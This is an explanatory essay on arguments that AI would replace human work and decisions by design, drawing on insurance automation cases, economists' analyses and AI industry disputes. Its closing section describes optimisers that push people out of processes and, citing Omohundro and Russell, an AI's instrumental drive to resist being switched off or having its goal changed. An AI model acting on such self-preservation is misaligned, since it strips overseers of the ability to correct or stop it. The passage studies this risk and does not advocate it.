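# Arguments that advanced AI would replace human labour and decision-making by design

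## What it means for AI to replace people by design

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things for which people otherwise use their minds, such as recognising a face, drafting a letter or deciding whether to pay an insurance claim. Economists, AI researchers and philosophers have contributed to arguments that AI would take over most of people's work and many of their decisions even if every system did exactly what its makers built it to do, because the companies that build AI, the firms that buy it and the governments that use it gain from replacing people. Many other warnings about AI concern accidents, in which a system does something nobody wanted.

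### Two automated claims systems

Travelers, a large American insurer, is a small-scale example of this pattern. In January 2026 its chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, told investment analysts that the staff of its claim call centres was down by a third and that the company would consolidate four centres into two that year (Carrier Management, 2026). More than half of all claims had become eligible for straight-through processing, in which software processes a claim without an employee working on it, and customers chose this option about two-thirds of the time. Based on these figures, software alone was handling at least roughly a third of the company's claims, which totalled 1.5 million in 2025.

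The week before, Travelers had also put an AI voice agent on its phone lines to take customers' first reports of a loss. OpenAI (2026), which supplied the underlying model, describes the agent as fully autonomous and reports that 85 to 90% of the customers who use it finish filing their claim with it. That figure excludes callers who ask for a person. Older, more ordinary automation presumably accounts for the third of the staff who had already gone, since the voice agent was only a week old.

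Nothing malfunctions in this story, unlike in the case of MiDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud by benefit claimants. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, with an error rate that reached 93%. Some of them lost wages, tax refunds or their homes. The State of Michigan (2022) agreed to a $20 million settlement with claimants who had sued over what its announcement calls an "auto-adjudication system". Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state also acknowledged that no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

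MiDAS went wrong by accusing innocent people, but the lack of an official to check its accusations was part of how the agency ran the system. A repaired MiDAS would have accused far fewer innocent people, but it could still have run with nobody checking. At Travelers, the call centres have fewer staff even though nothing there needs repair.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The usual terms for this difference come from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. Accidents meant systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the final step in a chain of causes. They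 added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the circumstances and incentives under which people act.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse by asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer would prevent an accident, and stopping a criminal would prevent misuse, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. They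 name the displacement of labour as one structural effect, which would follow if AI made it increasingly attractive to spend money on machines instead of workers.

The categories overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Later classifications still use three groups and note that they overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and places mass unemployment in the systemic group, where no single AI system has to behave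 badly.

Replacement by design belongs mainly under structure, though part of it fits poorly there. If a company sets out to build a machine that replaces workers, someone wanted that result, and a structural explanation somewhat understates their responsibility. If a system displaces people because its developers gave it a badly chosen goal, Grey and Segerie would count that as misalignment, which for them includes systems that work exactly as programmed but pursue something their developers did not want. Classification is difficult because "by design" can mean at least four things.

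### Four senses of "by design"

A developer may state replacement as its aim. OpenAI's 2018 charter comes close to this by committing the company to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming people is a step short of replacing them, and OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), keeps the mission, does not define AGI and writes a good deal about empowering people.

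Replacement may also follow from a system's objective, the goal or quantity that its developers train it or its users instruct it to pursue. Suppose an insurer tells an AI system to settle claims as fast as it can and lets it arrange the steps. Each human signature adds a delay, so a plan with fewer signatures does better on speed, the system's only measure, even though nobody asked for signatures to be removed.

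Replacement may instead be a choice that incentives favour. For example, a manager might see that a call costs less when a machine answers it than when a person does, and leave the next vacancy unfilled, even though the goal given to the software has nothing to do with staffing.

Finally, replacement may result from competition without any single actor intending it. Every insurer might prefer to keep its claims staff if the others kept theirs. But if none can afford higher costs than its competitors, all of them automate because they have little choice.

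Travelers fits some of these senses better than others. It has a clear financial incentive to replace people. Schnitzer told analysts that savings in claims handling improve the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims and on handling them. In its own account, Travelers doesn't state an aim of replacing people. When it announced the voice agent, it wrote that it was training call-centre employees and moving them into other roles, and that customers could reach a live specialist at any point. Replacing people doesn't serve the agent's objective either, since cutting staff doesn't make it better at collecting the details of a car accident or filing a claim. One company's results can't show whether competition forces insurers to replace people. Schnitzer described Travelers as a leader using its size and data to get ahead, which sounds like a free choice, though smaller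 insurers may experience the same facts as pressure.

### Tasks, tools and agents

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking whether an insurance policy covers spoiled food. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do, and augmentation means that a machine makes the person better at doing it. From here on, "replacement" means that an AI system does a piece of work or makes a decision in place of a person, and "displacement" means that somebody loses a job or income as a result.

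Replacement can happen without displacement. For example, a call centre can shrink its staff by a third through transfers and unfilled vacancies, without dismissing anyone. Other cases are harder to classify. Rodriguez (2026), in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, reports that postings for entry-level claims adjusters have fallen by 50% since early 2024. This could have happened without anyone losing a job, but some people did not get jobs they would otherwise have had. Hiring fewer beginners could also leave fewer experienced adjusters later.

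How far automating tasks leads to job losses depends on which of a job's tasks remain. In an invented example, a claims handler spends twenty minutes on each claim, nineteen of them on checks that software can do. After automation, the job still exists because the last minute of work needs a person, but one handler can process twenty times as many claims. Unless the number of claims rises to match, the employer needs fewer handlers.

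Tool AI advises or assists a person, who then acts, while an agent plans and acts on its own towards a goal. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) treats these as the ends of a spectrum, on which a system is more autonomous the less outside input and oversight its actions need. Delegation means giving an AI system authority to decide, whether or not a person keeps the formal right to overrule it. A human is in the loop if a person must approve the system's decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. Delegation can happen even with a human formally in the loop, as when a supervisor approves every recommendation without reading it.

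Aguirre also uses the initials of AGI to define it as a single system with high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Machines have long had one or two of these. A chess program is highly competent but can only play chess, and a chat assistant may be broad and competent but still need a user to direct each step. People combine all three, so Aguirre argues that a system that did the same could replace workers "one-for-one", taking over whole jobs and not just parts of them.

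Aguirre sets a higher standard than OpenAI, because full AGI in his sense performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts or above. OpenAI's definition covers only "most economically valuable work", so a system could qualify while people still did better at a sizeable minority of jobs. OpenAI also judges a system by the economically valuable work it can do, whereas Aguirre looks at properties of the system itself. The lower standard is enough to begin the argument about replacement, so AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most economically valuable cognitive work. Full automation goes much further, to a state in which machines can do, and mostly do, all economically valuable tasks without people, including physical ones.

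### Replacing labour and replacing decision-makers

AI can take over people's work while leaving the final decision to a person. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a system the German insurer built to handle Australian households' claims for the contents of their refrigerators after storms cut the power. Seven AI agents plan the steps, monitor data security, check that the policy covers the loss, confirm that the weather event took place, look for signs of fraud, calculate the payment and write a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The whole sequence takes less than five minutes. An Allianz executive uses "by design" to refer to the decision kept for humans: "By design, payout decisions are never automated."

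AI can also take over decisions while people keep their jobs. At Travelers, a predictive model scores every account in the home-insurance portfolio at renewal, and only those with the highest probable risk of loss go to underwriters, the employees who judge whether and on what terms to insure. The model now determines which accounts they review. Aguirre describes a much larger version, in which leaders take advice from a system far more capable than they are. If they can neither follow its reasoning nor tell whether it could have argued just as persuasively for the opposite course, he thinks the system is directing them rather than advising them.

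Sometimes AI replaces both human labour and human decision-making. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, with uncertain cases passing to human experts. A rule that protects human decision-making does little by itself to protect jobs. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reports that Allianz Partners, the group's travel and assistance unit, announced in July 2026 that it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions in Europe, roughly 7 or 8% of its workforce of more than 22,000, and cited AI as a reason. A different unit runs Nemo, so the cuts show only that one group can keep people in some decisions while cutting jobs elsewhere.

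The distinction between replacing people's labour and replacing their decision-making matters because the losses differ. Someone who loses work loses income and perhaps standing. A population that loses its say over decisions loses the means of correcting other losses, including lost work. Voters whose jobs had vanished could still tax the owners of the machines and share out the proceeds, as long as voters still governed. Loss of work is also easier to track, since payrolls and job postings record what happens to labour, but nothing so regular records who really made a decision. The 2026 safety report likewise lists labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy as separate systemic risks, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

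### The argument in five premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Capability: AI will do nearly all tasks and decisions at least as well as people.
2. Advantage: most of them are done cheaper, faster or better with no person involved.
3. Incentive: those who choose whether to involve people gain by using that advantage.
4. Competition: those who decline to use it lose ground to those who do.
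5. No restraint: nothing effective prevents any of this.

The conclusion is that AI will replace people in nearly all work and decision-making, with every system working as intended. Each premise has to hold for both labour and decision-making, and it could hold for one but not the other. None of the premises concerns developers' stated aims. Even if every AI company sincerely wanted to empower people, the conclusion would still follow as long as buyers had an incentive to replace them and competition added pressure to do so. Whether this outcome would be bad depends on who owns the machines and what people do with the time they gain.

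If one premise is false, a weaker conclusion usually still follows. If Capability is false, the rest of the argument still applies to the work AI can do well, so AI replaces only some labour and people crowd into the remaining work. If Advantage is false, AI could do nearly everything, but a person working with AI would do better than AI alone, or AI would cost too much to run. AI would then mostly augment workers, though an employer that could manage without its staff would have more bargaining power over their wages.

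The incentive to automate depends on who is choosing. A company that automates its call centre saves money on other people's salaries, but a chief executive who hands the running of the company to software gives up their own job. Legislators are in much the same position. If leaders have an incentive to replace workers but not themselves, AI would replace most workers while a small number of people kept making the decisions. That future is very different from one in which no humans make them.

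If the Competition premise is false, replacement can still spread, but a firm or country that refuses it can survive. An incentive can lead an organisation to automate even when it has no competitors. Michigan's unemployment agency had none, but it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, by Carr's account, and it automated its fraud decisions in the hope of saving money and raising revenue.

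Without the No restraint premise, the conclusion is only that AI would replace people unless laws, customs or institutions kept holding it back for as long as the other four premises stayed true. Anyone who makes the argument as a warning needs this conditional version, because warning people about something they cannot prevent is of little use. Aguirre says he expects replacement if AI development continues on its present course, and he wrote his essay to persuade governments to change that course.

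## Why developers and employers aim at replacement

The Incentive premise is that AI companies, and the employers and officials who use AI, gain by replacing people. A few developers say publicly that they want this. Most are more cautious in public, and both groups have money at stake in what they say.

### Companies that declare the aim

Mechanize, a start-up announced in April 2025, openly aims to replace human labour. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), wrote that they would help bring about "the full automation of the economy". They measured the market by total wages, which are about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide.

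Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to the leading AI labs, which use them to train models by reinforcement learning. A lab gives a model a task in the simulation, such as debugging an application or adding a feature to a program, and trains it using the grade its work receives. Mechanize is starting with software engineering, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. The labs may not share that goal, but they are buying the simulations to train models that can do more of what employees do.

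No vendor could collect the whole $60 trillion. If several companies sold AI that could do an accountant's work, competition would push the price towards the cost of running the software, and most of the savings would go to the accountants' former employers or those employers' customers. The total would also shrink if automation pushed wages down. Even so, 1% of the American wage bill is $180 billion a year, which is enough to interest investors.

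The founders expect wages to fall. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the automation of all labour inevitable and accept that it could push wages below what a person needs to survive. They still want full automation because they expect income from investments, rents and government payments to make up for the lost wages many times over. They calculate that if the economy and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

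Barnett and colleagues compare full automation to Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94% of the workforce and only citizens are eligible for most welfare benefits. Machines would take the place of the migrants, and all of humanity would take the place of the citizens. But Qatari citizens receive these benefits because of their standing with the state, so the comparison works only if people keep that standing once machines do the work. Barnett and colleagues reply that democracies have redistributed more as they grew richer, even though wealthy people had every reason to resist. That trend is real, but it occurred in countries that needed most of their citizens to work, which would no longer be true under full automation.

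The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, argues that the large AI labs share the goal of replacing human labour that Mechanize, a small company, states openly. His book *Obsolete* (2026) calls their effort the "Obsoleting Project" and describes AGI as a new type of machine that produces labour itself instead of goods or services. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, credits Lovely with pointing out that AI companies have been "remarkably candid" about wanting to do away with human labour. In *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, Lovely writes that the "Obsoleting Machine" does not yet exist, though he sees Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as attempts at one.

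Lovely relies on OpenAI's definition of AGI, which does not state replacement as a goal. But the definition's standard is outperforming people, which would be an odd target for a company that mainly wanted to make workers better at their jobs. Such a company would measure what people achieve with the system's help.

A company's declared aim is good evidence of what it will try to build, but much weaker evidence that it can build it or that employers would use it to replace their staff. The declaration may also be advertising. A start-up seeking investors has a reason to describe its market as all the wages in the world, while a company worried about public anger has a reason to call a similar product an assistant. In *This AI company wants to take your job*, a New York Times article published in The Star, the reporter recalls technology executives insisting for years that they were "augmenting"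 workers, and thinks they were lying.

### Executives who softened their forecasts

In mid-2026 some executives went back to saying that AI would assist workers. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, had said in February that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in June he said he expected AI to help these workers complete tasks rather than replace their roles. Altman had said in May that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off".

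Mousicos also counts Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, among those who retreated. Other reporting makes this doubtful. *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, published by the American news site Axios in late May 2026, describes the two companies as opposing camps and reports that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah had just repeated Amodei's warnings at a Vatican conference. In November Amodei was still saying that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption.

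Altman and Suleyman were revising forecasts, and a company that learns office jobs are disappearing more slowly than it expected may still go on building systems that can do them. In Mousicos's account of their remarks, neither man described any change in what his company was building. Their revised forecasts are better evidence about the Capability and Advantage premises, since they suggest that people close to the technology had overestimated how soon employers could do without junior staff.

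### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

No major AI company has declared an aim for decision-making comparable to Mechanize's. The closest example emerged in a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than people. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should, provided it is safe.

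Mills reports an argument that starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that these cars are safer than human drivers, the argument goes, people should drive much less, if at all. By the same logic, once an AI system is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, keeping a person in charge leads to avoidable deaths, and refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. This gives well-meaning people an incentive to remove humans from decisions even when nobody profits, and the incentive grows as the systems improve.

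Mills linked this view to things Amodei had said over several years. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists, and he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, so for those cases he accepts the Advantage premise but rejects replacement.

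Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

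Amodei replied to Axios the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which also promise efficient decisions but sacrifice self-determination. He objected that the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that having AI complete such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases".

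This distinction is clear enough for a parliament and a taxi, but less clear for some of Amodei's earlier examples, since a system that allocates resources across an economy does much of what a government does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its report. The denial and the report can both be true, because Amodei was describing his own position and the unnamed sources were describing what some of his employees think.

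Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Suleyman agreed, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (Constantin, 2026). The charge seems largely fair with regard to the products, since all these companies sell systems that do increasingly complex work with less supervision. It also applies to Anthropic, which said that Claude already wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. People outside Anthropic also expect a handover. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that this expectation was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though only some of them welcome it.

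One small company has publicly said it wants to automate all labour, and the head of a large one has expressed willingness to delegate particular kinds of decision to AI. There is no public record of any company planning to have AI govern.

### Which technologies raise the value of workers

Financial incentives could favour replacing workers, whatever executives say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei calls AI a "glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, and fears that this makes it very hard for civilisation to restrain AI. But the money doesn't by itself favour replacing workers over helping them, because companies could also charge for tools that make people more productive.

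In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) try to explain why companies would choose replacement. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Type of technology | What it does | Example | Pro-worker? |
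|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers more effective at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at tasks they already do | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Moves tasks from workers to machines | A robot that installs cables | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do what only experts could do before | A device that lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen | Ambiguous |
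| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new human expertise | Fibre-optic networks, which someone has to plan and maintain | Yes |

Their longest example concerns aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy. With the first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, an uncertified worker wears a helmet with cameras and sensors and follows the system's instructions. The airline still needs someone to do the physical work, at least until robots are dexterous enough, but it no longer needs a trained mechanic and would be foolish to pay for one. The system takes over the mechanic's judgement, which reverses the arrangement at Allianz's Project Nemo, where software does the work and an employee decides.

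The second tool, the AMT Assistant, is designed for mechanics (AMT is short for their job title). It analyses photographs and diagnostic data, suggests tests and repairs, fills in paperwork and generates practice cases for training. This gives mechanics new work, because they can take on rare and difficult faults they could not handle before. But it also lets beginners do some work that previously required experience, which may reduce experienced mechanics' pay advantage. The tool therefore belongs partly under new tasks and partly under expertise-levelling.

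AMT Liftoff, the third, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them on the job. Spacecraft maintenance is growing quickly, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that almost nobody does it yet, so the newcomers don't displace existing workers or lower their pay. They admit that such cases are rare. In a few years these mechanics will be the established workers, and a better version of Liftoff will train others to compete with them.

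The verdicts depend on how the three economists think markets set pay. Workers earn a high wage for their expertise if the work needs it and few people have it. An air traffic controller in the United States earns about $145,000 a year and a school crossing guard around $40,000. Both keep people safe from traffic, but nearly any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days. A tool that makes electricians faster doesn't change who can do the work, and it may lower their pay if the price of an installation falls by more than their output rises. A tool that spreads expertise raises the pay of those who gain it and may lower the pay of those who already had it. Automation can make an economy richer, and sometimes raises wages, but it makes the expertise it replaces less valuable. Only new tasks increase demand for expertise without reducing that demand elsewhere.

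Acemoglu and colleagues can use the word "unambiguously" for this last type partly because of how they define new work. If tasks count as new only when they need scarce expertise, it isn't surprising that they benefit experts. Amazon, for example, created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery. Many of these occupations were arguably new, but Acemoglu and colleagues count them as closer to "more work" than to "new work" because the skills were plentiful and the pay was low.

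### How a firm can profit from a worse machine

Pro-worker tools should appeal to employers too, since they let the same staff produce more. If automation is more profitable, a firm that chooses it is doing what markets normally reward, so Acemoglu and colleagues need a further reason to think firms automate too much. Their main reason concerns what economists call rents, here meaning the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Workers whose specialised knowledge is essential to a profitable product can often bargain for a rent. Managers then have a reason to make these workers easier to replace, because part of the rent would go to shareholders and the managers themselves.

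A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can reduce total output. A technician produces $140,000 worth of goods a year, after materials, and earns $100,000, leaving the firm $40,000. The technician's next-best job pays $70,000, so $30,000 of the wage is rent. A machine does the same work less well, producing $125,000 worth of goods a year, and costs $80,000 a year to run.

The firm automates because it makes $45,000 with the machine, $5,000 more than before. The technician takes the other job and earns $30,000 less. The economy as a whole is therefore $25,000 poorer, assuming that the other job's wage matches what the technician produces there and that the machine's cost matches what the same resources could have produced elsewhere. The firm's output falls by $15,000. Without the rent, the technician would have earned $70,000 and the firm would have kept $70,000, far more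 than the $45,000 it makes with the machine.

Let *w* be the worker's wage, *o* the wage in their next-best job, *c* the cost of the machine and *d* the value of the output lost by using it. The firm gains from automating when *c* + *d* is less than *w*, but the economy gains only when *c* + *d* is less than *o*. When the sum falls between *o* and *w*, the firm profits from automating even though the economy as a whole is worse off. In the example, the sum is $95,000, which falls between *o* at $70,000 and *w* at $100,000.

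This weakens the link between Advantage and Incentive in the five-premise argument. The machine in the example produces less than the technician and uses resources worth more than the technician's time would be elsewhere. It has no real advantage, yet the firm still has an incentive to use it. Replacement could therefore go further than a comparison of human and machine performance would suggest.

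The technician could avoid replacement by offering to stay for $90,000. The firm would then keep $50,000, more than with the machine, and the technician would still earn more than anywhere else. If such bargains are possible, the threat of automation reduces workers' rents without anyone being replaced. If they aren't, perhaps because a union contract fixes pay or because neither side trusts the other to keep the deal, the firm buys the machine. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo which finds that firms do aim automation at tasks with high rents, which reduces workers' earnings. They add that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it.

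Control over staff is a related motive. In the Jacobin article *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), Lovely traces it back to the first computers, whose design he connects with labour discipline. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two recent systems that they guess are technically very similar. One is an assistant for cleaners that suggests products and methods, checks the finished work with a camera and is meant to make them more independent. The other is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses its Flex delivery drivers. The app makes decisions that a supervisor would once have made, while drivers still make the deliveries. Acemoglu and colleagues can't say which approach works better, or whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

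### Why developers build for automation

Developers respond to what customers will pay for. If developers think employers mainly want to cut costs, they build products that do that, and the tools they make to help workers are late to market and half finished. Acemoglu and colleagues expect competition to correct this eventually if such tools are profitable.

The habits and size of the leading AI companies may delay a shift away from replacing workers. These companies already know how to build automation software and sell it to large firms, so another such product is the easiest to add. Many start-ups build on their platforms or hope to sell them technology, which gives the start-ups a reason to focus on automation too. Workers sometimes add to the delay by resisting tools that require them to learn new skills.

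Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the ideals of computer scientists, who they say have from the beginning seen a machine that can outthink people at every cognitive task as the field's highest goal. Belief in that goal changes which investments seem sensible, because a company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to spend those years developing a tool for mechanics. If enough companies reason this way, employers looking for such tools will find few.

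The three economists think AGI is distant. They argue for collaboration partly on the grounds that a tool that advises a surgeon can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, whereas a robotic surgeon has to work almost perfectly. That argument was reasonable in February 2026, but it gets weaker as systems make fewer mistakes. By November, Mills was reporting that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced industry insiders that superintelligence was imminent.

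Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, criticised the ideal of human-like AI in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether they could pass for people in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that imitation is a poor goal even for someone who only cares about wealth, because most of the growth in living standards since ancient times has come from doing new things. If the ancient Greeks had built machines that did all the work of their time, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

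The trap is that workers replaced by AI lose most of the power they would need to change course. Employers still need workers whom AI augments, so those workers can insist on a share of what they help to produce. Workers whom it replaces lose bargaining power at work and later political influence, and so become dependent on whoever controls the machines. Brynjolfsson thinks that technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate. An executive, for instance, can often replace a person with a machine within an existing process, whereas augmentation may mean redesigning the whole process. His argument is also a reply to the Qatar comparison, since he predicts that people who are no longer useful to an economy will find it harder to claim a share of its income.

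### The tax on workers and the tax on machines

American tax law adds to the incentive. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate on labour was roughly 25 to 34%, while the rate on equipment and software had fallen to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

Payroll taxes account for part of this gap. Employers pay 7.65% on top of most wages, and employees pay the same rate out of them. For an aircraft mechanic earning $79,000, the airline's share is about $6,000 a year, which it would not owe on a machine or a software subscription. The mechanic also pays income tax, so the airline has to offer a higher wage to provide the same take-home pay.

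The rest comes largely from how quickly a company can write off what it buys. Suppose a company spends $100 on equipment and can deduct the full amount at once. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, it saves $21 in tax immediately and later pays 21% of whatever the equipment earns. The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost in return for 21% of the proceeds, so the corporate tax hardly discourages the purchase. Slower write-offs are worth less because the company waits longer for the savings.

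The 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately, but it scheduled that deduction to shrink from 2023. By the start of 2025 companies could deduct only 40% of the cost immediately, so the gap was beginning to narrow. In July 2025 Congress reversed this with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which made the full write-off permanent for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. The 5% estimate presumably fits the present law better than the law of early 2025.

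These rules treat all kinds of technology alike, so an airline could write off the AMT Assistant as quickly as the Automator. The tax gap favours automation only because the Automator, unlike the Assistant, saves on taxed wages. The write-off matters more to companies that build data centres than to a firm that rents AI by the month, since the firm can already deduct rental fees straight away. That firm's tax advantage comes mostly from avoiding taxes on wages. A tax saving of a few thousand dollars per worker can decide a close case, but it won't lead an employer to replace someone whose work no machine can do.

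### Objections to the economists' case

The economist Joshua Gans finds the category of pro-worker AI confused. A pro-worker technology is supposed to expand what workers can do while keeping their expertise valuable. But expertise, as Autor uses the word, has to be scarce, so the first goal tends to undermine the second. Gans points out that education does what Acemoglu and colleagues find ambiguous. Literate people earned a premium when few could read and write, and lost it once schools taught everyone else, but hardly anyone would call universal education bad for workers.

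This is a strong objection to the definition. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society, and that expertise-levelling can help many people. For example, ride-hailing apps lowered taxi drivers' relative earnings but opened the occupation to many more people. This concession makes it harder to see why policy should aim for "pro-worker" technology, when a technology that helped a million low-paid people at the expense of a few thousand well-paid ones would not clearly qualify.

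Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which type a technology will be. Acemoglu and colleagues present an AI aid for teachers as pro-worker because it would help them teach in more sophisticated ways, but it might also let many more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. Gans would rather begin by identifying a cost that market prices leave out, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels. He finds it hard to connect the policies Acemoglu and colleagues list with any such cost.

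The technician example holds up better against these objections than the definition does. It doesn't mention pro-worker technology, and it identifies a specific failure, which is that the firm ignores the rent its technician loses. But it can't show how often real firms are in that position. Acemoglu and colleagues also make the wider claim that AI investment leans towards automation, but they acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates and that their evidence is "anecdotal".

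They also describe several tools that assist workers rather than replace them. The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric built an assistant that reportedly halved the time its engineers needed for maintenance reports, and the engineers still correct its recommendations. At the US patent office, almost 80% of examiners had used AI search by June 2024. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that speaks to customers for couriers with impaired hearing, which closed the gap between their customer reviews and the better ones other couriers had received. These employers built tools for workers despite market conditions that are supposed to discourage doing so. Schneider could still end up needing fewer engineers, for the same reason that faster checks reduce the need for claims handlers.

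## What a system built to pursue a goal does with the people around it

An employer may replace people to save on wages, but an AI system could push people out of a process even when nobody involved cares about wages. This can happen whenever a system optimises, meaning that it searches for the course of action that scores highest on its objective, because a plan without people may score higher.

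### Objectives that omit people

An optimiser gives weight only to what its objective measures and to whatever affects that measure, so it keeps people only where they improve the result. The insurer's system, whose only objective is to settle claims fast, would therefore drop human signatures. It would keep an employee whose checks prevented mistakes, provided the objective counted the time lost when a claim has to be reopened. Removing people in this way involves no hostility, because the objective does not distinguish slow employees from slow equipment.

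In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) mathematically model a world with limited resources, in which a machine's objective covers only some of the features a person cares about. They give conditions under which optimising such an objective indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. Roughly, the machine keeps taking resources from the features its objective omits to improve the ones it includes. Having a say in decisions could be one of the omitted features. They also show that results improve if the objective can refer to everything that matters to the person, or if the person can revise it over time. Revising the objective keeps the person in charge only as long as the system allows the revisions.

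An optimiser may have a reason not to let people switch it off. Instrumental goals are subgoals that help with almost any final goal, and in 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro listed self-preservation among them. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A new objective would also interfere with the original goal, since a robot with new orders to fetch tea no longer fetches coffee.

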